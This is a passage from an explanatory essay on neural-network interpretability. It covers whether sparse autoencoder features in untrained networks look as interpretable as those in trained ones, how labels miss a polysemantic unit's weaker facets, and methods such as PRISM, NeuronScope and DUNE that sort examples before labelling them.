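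The random weights have given each property a new direction but left the list z unchanged. The same few properties still account for the numbers, and an autoencoder can look for them as it would in a trained network. Researchers use the term superposition when a layer can represent more properties than it has positions because only a few are present at once. Heap and colleagues' first explanation is that text already has this structure when it enters the network, and random layers preserve it.

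Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, which this equation ignores. The second explanation is that random networks strengthen the structure or even create it. To test this, the researchers passed artificial data through a small random network. Autoencoders then needed almost as few active features to describe pure noise as to describe data built from a few properties at a time. Passing word embeddings through a random network also made them easier to describe with few features.

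The researchers leave open which explanation matters more. The first seems more important for labelling, because a label needs a consistent link between the feature and the text, and sparse patterns that a random network creates out of noise would have no such link. The noise control fits this view. Its layers were fully trained, but a token no longer had the same embedding each time, and its features scored badly.

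### Right about the list, wrong about the network

A labeller who reads the examples for the "papers" feature and writes "the word 'papers'" is describing a real pattern, and a second labeller would probably agree with her. The label may also predict the feature's activations on new text very well, so it could deservedly pass every test of agreement and prediction.

She is wrong only if she adds that the network has learned to recognise papers, because this network is untrained and has learned nothing. The pattern exists because the same word recurs in the text and enters the network in the same form every time.

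Comparing the top examples with random sentences won't expose this mistake, because the top examples really do have more in common. Looking at weaker activations won't expose it either. When Bricken and colleagues ran their own version of the untrained-network control, many features from the random network responded to the same token even at the weakest levels, more consistently than single-token features from the trained network. Checking weaker activations therefore makes these features look better, although the same check exposes neurons whose top ten examples are misleading.

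An untrained network is the right comparison for claims about learning, but many labels aren't claims about learning. Someone who wants a detector for the word "papers" can use the feature whether or not it came from training. A trained network may well use information about single tokens that an untrained one only passes along, so finding the same feature in both doesn't show that it is useless in the trained network.

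Human labellers might find these features even easier to describe than Llama did. In one random model, a feature was active on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". Llama's label began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". A careful person would have had a good chance of noticing the three letters and writing a much more accurate label, but that label would still have revealed nothing about what the network had learned.

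### Have people rated features from a random network?

Heap and colleagues didn't use human raters, but Bricken and colleagues already had, in an appendix to their 2023 study. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer network, trained an autoencoder on the result, and assessed its features both by hand and automatically.

On the automated test of activations, the median score was higher for the shuffled network than for the trained one, but human raters scored the trained network's features higher. In their ratings, the shuffled network's features fell into two groups. One group scored 0, like most neurons, and the other scored higher but still below the trained network's features.

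The rating scale is a simpler explanation for the gap in scores than people's ability to tell the two kinds of feature apart by reading examples. Up to three points depend on the tokens that a feature promotes, and in a shuffled network these are arbitrary. A feature from that network that responds perfectly to one word can earn 3 points for confidence, 5 for its activating tokens, 3 for being specific and none for its effects. Its total is at most 11, below the trained features' median of 12. Bricken and colleagues also attribute the better group's lower scores to this part of the scale.

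So the human ratings separated the networks partly because the rater saw more than a list of examples. If he had seen only the activating text, as most labellers do, he might have rated the single-word features as highly as the automated test did. The other group of features would still have distinguished the shuffled network, since even a generous reader could make little sense of them.

The researchers also tried informally to interpret features from the shuffled network. Some responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code. The researchers couldn't think of interpretations of these that made much sense, and they invited readers to look for themselves.

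Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of their autoencoders at or near random values but used a trained language model. They also inspected some features by eye and found convincing themes, such as words expressing kindness, but they had picked the features with the highest automated scores. No study appears to have asked several blinded raters to judge features from trained and untrained networks shuffled together. Such a study could show raters the examples first and the promoted tokens afterwards, which would show how much each contributes to their judgments.

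### What training adds

Researchers who defend sparse autoencoders can accept all these results. According to a forum post, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several of them called Heap and colleagues' findings valid but thought the automated labelling method partly explained them. Heap and colleagues themselves note that their result is about average scores, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks.

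Averages can easily hide this kind of difference. For example, a random network might have 80 single-token features that score 0.9 and 20 incoherent ones that score 0.4. A trained network might have 50 single-token features that score 0.9 and 50 features for abstract topics that score 0.7, because topics are harder to describe. Both networks average 0.8, though only the trained one has learned any topics.

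To look behind the averages, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is token t's share of the total activation in the feature's top examples, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

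In trained models, average entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it tended to stay low. In the random versions of the largest model, high-entropy features, which respond to many different tokens, tended to have labels that predicted poorly. The trained version had some high-entropy features with accurate labels, so a single description covered many different words. This is the study's best evidence that training produces something labellers can find that random networks don't reproduce.

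Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction. The noise control had the highest entropy, even though its features were meaningless. To count as abstract, a feature needs both a wide spread of tokens and a label that works, so average entropy is no more reliable than an average label score.

Another defence relies on what features do to the network's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that their autoencoder never sees the later part of the network, so if a feature's effects there match its label, the match must come from the network and not just from the text. They asked Claude to judge from each label which tokens the feature would promote. Its median accuracy was 74% for features of the trained network, 53% for neurons and 50%, the chance level, for features of the shuffled network. When they forced some features to stay active, the network also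 wrote text that matched those features' interpretations.

This comparison clearly separates the networks, which the test of activations failed to do. It may be harder to use in larger models, where there are many layers between a feature and the output. Liu and colleagues found that accurate descriptions of a feature's input and output often differ in meaning, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that the feature is an accident of the data.

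A successful intervention also doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the network's own components. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders by editing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone. For example, they replaced some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72, and those whose directions had to stay close to random starting points scored 0.73. Autoencoders with fixed random directions still scored around 0.6.

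The model in that experiment was fully trained, so it had learned the facts about Paris. The test procedure also selected which features to swap and could combine as many as necessary. The result therefore shows that a large collection of nearly random directions can be enough to edit what a network has learned, so a successful edit does not prove that each feature has the right label.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, to test how many autoencoders would find. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, even though their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth type recovered 43%. In this test, autoencoders could reconstruct the data well while missing most of the features it was built from, though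 real networks may be easier or harder.

A fairer comparison between trained and untrained networks would match features by how many different tokens activate them. Researchers would then compare a label such as "economic development" with labels for equally varied features from a random network, rather than with "the word 'papers'". They could also check whether a list of single tokens predicts the feature's activations as well as the label does. If the list does as well, the label may still be useful, but its accuracy isn't evidence that the network has learned the concept.

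## Units with several meanings and the label that names only one

A feature that is active on many different words may represent one abstract topic or respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in Inception V1, the image network from the first forced-choice experiments, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, nothing that cats and cars have in common explains this, as far as anyone can tell.

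*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes a similar case, a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. The automatic labeller MILAN missed the cupcakes. A label like "dog faces" is correct but incomplete, and a researcher who uses the unit to find dogs will also get cupcakes.

A label can miss one of a unit's meanings because the list of top examples doesn't include it, or because the labeller ignores the examples that show it. Showing more examples can help only with the first problem.

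### When the facet never reaches the list

Suppose a unit responds to dog faces and cupcakes, and the dataset has equal numbers of each. Its activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and the mean is 5 for dog faces and 4 for cupcakes, so the two distributions overlap a lot. A researcher draws ten examples at random from the images with activations above 7.

A dog face exceeds 7 with probability 0.0228, and a cupcake with probability 0.00135. The cupcakes' share of the images above the cut-off is therefore

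0.00135 / (0.0228 + 0.00135) ≈ 0.056

and the chance that none of the ten exemplars shows a cupcake is

(1 − 0.056)¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

So 56% of lists contain no cupcakes, although cupcakes are half of what the unit responds to. Another 33% contain exactly one, which a labeller could easily take for a stray. Only 1.6% contain three or more, the minimum that counted as a pattern in the BERT experiment.

A lower cut-off helps a great deal:

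| Cut-off | Cupcakes' share of the images above it | Chance that ten exemplars include no cupcake |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.3% | 79% |
| 7 | 5.6% | 56% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 26% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 6% |
| 4 | 37.3% | 1% |
| None | 50% | 0.1% |

The researcher can keep using the strongest examples. If five examples have activations above 7 and the other five are drawn at random from all the dog faces and cupcakes, the chance of missing the cupcakes falls to 2.3%. Labelling procedures that add examples from each quarter of the activation range get much of this benefit.

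A larger dataset makes the problem worse if the list stays the same length. With about 415 images of each kind, ten images would exceed 7. With 100,000 of each kind, the top ten would all exceed about 8.7, and the list would contain no cupcakes 89% of the time. The weaker facet would have to be about 17 times as common as the stronger one to supply half the images above 7.

The label "dog faces" becomes less reliable as the activation falls. At an activation of x, the odds that the image shows a dog face rather than a cupcake are e^(x − 4.5) to 1. The odds are about 12 to 1 at an activation of 7 and even at 4.5. At 3, a cupcake is more than four times as likely as a dog face.

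One remedy is to put weights in the label. Linear Explanations does this, and it did best in a comparison of labeling programs by Oikarinen and colleagues, who give "3 × dog + 2 × cat" as an example of its labels. A reader of this label knows both meanings and which to expect at the highest activations.

The numbers in this example are invented, and real units are less tidy. The example assumes that weak activations are as meaningful as strong ones. If many weak activations are noise, lowering the cut-off will add pictures unrelated to either facet along with the cupcakes.

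### When the labeller passes over it

MILAN's label left out the cupcakes, although they were in the images it was given. People sometimes write more complete labels. For one unit, a worker wrote "heads and balloons", while MILAN wrote "Faces of things".

The MILAN paper prints one human description for each of 18 randomly chosen units. By a generous count, six of the descriptions name more than one kind of thing, including "fruit, insects, food" and "sign or monument, keyboard". For three of those six units, MILAN's label names only one kind: "Faces of things", "Food" and "Grass". A person had described the "Grass" unit as "green animals and plants".

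So people can name several facets, at least when the instructions warn them, as these did, that the pictures might show several things. The descriptions don't show how often people leave out a facet they could see, because nobody independently recorded what was on each list. The worker who left the trees out of her description of the plaid-shirt unit may have overlooked them or thought they were background.

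There are reasons to expect such omissions. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, people who had to explain a pattern made more mistakes on the exceptions to it. Some labelling instructions also call for omissions. For example, Mai and colleagues told experts to categorise each feature by its primary function. But none of the labelling experiments described so far measured how often people omit a visible facet, and there may be no controlled study of it.

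Such a study would need lists whose contents the researchers know. Some lists could mix pictures of two clearly different things, such as five dog faces and five cupcakes, or eight of one and two of the other. Other lists would contain only dog faces, or nine dog faces and one unrelated picture, so that labellers who mention everything they see would also make mistakes. The researchers would tell half the labellers that the pictures have something in common, and the other half that the pictures might show several things.

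After writing a label, each person would say whether the list included any cupcakes. This would separate people who overlooked the cupcakes from those who saw them and left them out. About 200 independent labels for each mixture would be enough to measure the omission rate to within seven percentage points.

### Sorting the examples before labelling them

A program can sort the examples into groups first, so that researchers don't have to rely on a labeller to notice every facet. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) did this in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* to improve synthetic images. Earlier methods often mixed a neuron's facets into one confusing picture, for example by combining a red pepper with a green one.

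For a neuron inside the network, they took the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most. They grouped these images by how similar the activations they produced in the network were, and averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each group. The program then started from each blurry average, instead of random noise, and adjusted the pixels to raise the neuron's activation.

For the output neuron that detects grocery stores, the method generated separate images of rows of produce, a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets, but facets became more diverse in higher layers. The published examples from hidden layers were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such diversity is.

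The grocery store neuron responds to several kinds of images, but it isn't polysemantic, since "grocery store" covers them all. Sorting the images by appearance doesn't distinguish this neuron from one that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. Nguyen and colleagues also had to choose the number of groups by hand, and they call finding the true number an important open question.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, looked for different meanings at different strengths of activation. Their program divides a unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest. For each range, it uses a collection of annotated pictures to find the combination of up to three concepts, such as "black or blue or sky", that best matches where the unit was active. One neuron's labels included a windmill, a closet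 and an amusement park in different ranges. Another neuron responded to streets in every range, but the settings became more specific as the activation rose.

La Rosa and colleagues read the labels for 128 randomly chosen units and judged about 85% of the units to be polysemantic. Mu and Andreas, who looked only at the highest activations, had put the figure at 31%. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective and give only an indication.

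Part of the increase may come from having more labels to judge. If each range had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, of units would have them in at least one of the five ranges. Real ranges aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the jump from 31% to 85% doesn't require weak activations to be more mixed than strong ones. A labelling error in any of the five ranges could also make a unit look polysemantic.

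Many of the weakest activations may mean nothing. In the lowest range, 93% of units received vague labels, mostly combinations of colours, and the program gave the same kind of label to units in untrained networks. A labeller who samples from the whole range should therefore expect some examples with no theme. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers treated the vague labels. They can't all have counted as extra meanings, because that would have left at most 7% of units with a single meaning, and 15% were classed that way.

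### Do the missing facets matter?

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis that covers the same five-range method, found that the wider ranges changed the network's predictions about as much as the narrow top range did. This suggests that weaker facets can affect the output, so a label that omits them may leave out something the network uses.

The MILAN paper, however, has evidence that neurons with unrelated facets may matter less than others. The researchers removed neurons from an image classifier, starting with those whose automatic descriptions contained the most dissimilar words. This reduced accuracy much less than removing neurons at random. But the descriptions had errors and may have missed many neurons with unrelated facets.

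Even a neuron that contributes little to average accuracy can cause strange mistakes. One neuron in that classifier had a description that mentioned animals and vehicles, and it strongly influenced the network's answers for both hermit crabs and jeeps. When the researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the image as "amphibian". In ImageNet, the image collection they used, that class is an amphibious vehicle, though they present the result as a vehicle being mistaken for an animal. The answer was still wrong, but it is poor evidence that the neuron made the network confuse vehicles with animals.

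### Several labels for one language model neuron

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) applies to language models the idea of sorting examples before labeling them. For each unit, PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of activations, sorts them by meaning into five groups and has a language model label each group. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's labels for it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles such as "a".

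To test a label, another step generates ten new texts that fit it and compares the unit's activations on them with those on 1,000 random texts. The score is the probability that a text of one kind activates the unit more than a text of the other, so a useless label scores about 0.5. These are the averages for 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL:

| Labels tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best of PRISM's five labels | 0.85 |
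| Average of PRISM's five labels | 0.65 |
| One label per neuron, from an older method | 0.64 |
| Best of five labels taken from other neurons | 0.65 |
| Average of five labels taken from other neurons | 0.52 |

The best of five labels will score well partly because there were five to choose from. Labels taken from other neurons reached 0.65 this way, which is a fairer baseline for PRISM's 0.85 than the older method's 0.64. PRISM still scored much higher, so at least one of its labels usually captured something real.

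However, these scores don't show that the neurons needed five labels. If a neuron had five facets and PRISM had described them all correctly, all five labels should have scored well, but their average score was about the same as that of a single label from the older method. PRISM always makes five groups, even for a neuron with one meaning, so it can't count facets. Instead, it measures how similar the five labels are.

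One member of the research team labelled the five groups for each of six units without seeing the program's labels. For one neuron, both the person and the program mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but the person also wrote "separation" and "encryption", while the program had "recollection" and "personal experiences". The person's ratings of how mixed each unit was correlated strongly with the program's. Six units and one team member are too few to establish much, though. The excerpts were also already grouped, and someone reading an unsorted list might have missed some of these facets.

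*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of facets vary. GPT-4o writes broad explanations of a neuron's top texts, then splits them into single conditions. The program groups conditions with similar meanings and refines one description from each group, using simulation scores as feedback. On average, it found 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

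These numbers count descriptions, some of which overlap. One Llama neuron received three: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and the names of any towns. The third includes the other two, so this looks like uncertainty about how general the label should be rather than three separate facets. The researchers studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may well respond to more things than a typical neuron does.

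A method designed to keep all of a neuron's meanings can still lose one. In the worked example in *NeuronScope*, one of the first explanations was that the neuron responds to words such as "calculate" and "compute". The six final descriptions are all about computer code, including its symbols, comments and errors, and none mentions calculation. GPT-4o may have been wrong about the link with calculation, but the paper doesn't report a test that ruled out the link.

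The share of units that need more than one description is therefore unknown. Testing whether an extra description improves predictions on new inputs is a better criterion than counting groups. By that standard, combining several concepts helped in *Beyond Top Activations*, though more in one image network than in the other. The number of concepts a unit needs also depends on the program's vocabulary. A unit that needs "turtles", "whales" and "sharks" may need only one label if "sea animals" is available.

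### One concept that looks like several

A person can also make the opposite mistake and call a unit polysemantic because she doesn't recognise the one thing it responds to. The examples for Choi and colleagues' neuron for word fragments such as "stab" and "LAB" included a legal notice, a bug report and foreign-language text. A labeller could have listed these as separate facets, but a single label about letters predicted the activations very well.

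Predicting how a unit will respond to new examples can expose this mistake. New pictures of cupcakes should activate a unit that has a cupcake facet, but most new legal notices won't activate a neuron that responds to "ab".

*Zoom In* reports that many neurons seem mysterious at first but usually turn out to have a simple explanation, while others respond to unrelated things. Whether the things seem related can depend on the viewer. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a neuron, from an earlier study of the image network ResNet-50, that responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Clocks and combination locks both have round dials with numbers, so a viewer who thinks of "dials" needs two descriptions instead of three. Another concept might include the birds too, but it isn't obvious what that would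 be.

A network may use concepts that we have no words for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. On this definition, a person's failure to find a common theme in a unit's top examples doesn't prove that there is none. But claiming that a confusing unit has a hidden theme requires separate evidence, since anyone could say that some unknown concept unites dog faces and cupcakes.

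The evidence favours separate facets for the cat-and-car neuron. *What are polysemantic neurons?*, an introductory article, points out that images resembling a cat's face, a car or a furry leg each activate the neuron strongly on their own. Strong activation did not require an image of some feature that cats and cars might share.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because units with a single meaning can behave the same way. Nguyen and colleagues started their program from blends of two ostrich photographs, one a close-up of heads against the sky and the other a distant view of birds on a grassy plain. The program usually drew one of the two scenes rather than a hybrid, even though the neuron's only function was to detect ostriches.

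Another approach is to check how the activation arises. A unit's total, apart from a constant, is a sum of contributions wⱼqⱼ, where qⱼ is the activation of unit j in the previous layer and wⱼ is the weight on it. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) groups a unit's top inputs by which of these contributions are large. If cat faces and car fronts activate the unit through different units in the previous layer, they fall into different groups. The program infers the number of groups from the data, then splits the unit into parts that add up exactly to the original. In one image network, it split one unit into two parts and another into four.

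The parts were easier to describe than the original units. On a test of how well a single concept predicts activations across the whole dataset, the average score was 10.5 for the original units and 34.1 for the parts. Bağcı and colleagues assume that different concepts use different routes. That may be true, but one concept can also use several routes, so separate routes don't prove separate meanings. Red and green peppers, for example, probably reach a pepper neuron through different colour detectors.

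Someone who has a candidate for the shared concept can test it more directly with new inputs. Nguyen and colleagues found a neuron whose top 15 images included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. They suggested that it might represent "something underwater" or might combine several things, and two further methods of analysing the neuron didn't settle the question.

Researchers could show this neuron pictures of a coral reef and a sunken ship, which are underwater but aren't any of the four things on the list. They could also show it a turtle on a beach and a whale skeleton in a museum. If the neuron represents "something underwater", the reef and the ship should activate it more. If it has separate facets for the animals and divers, the turtle and perhaps the skeleton should activate it more. The same test isn't yet possible for the cat-and-car neuron, because nobody has proposed a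 shared concept that researchers could use to predict which other pictures should activate it.
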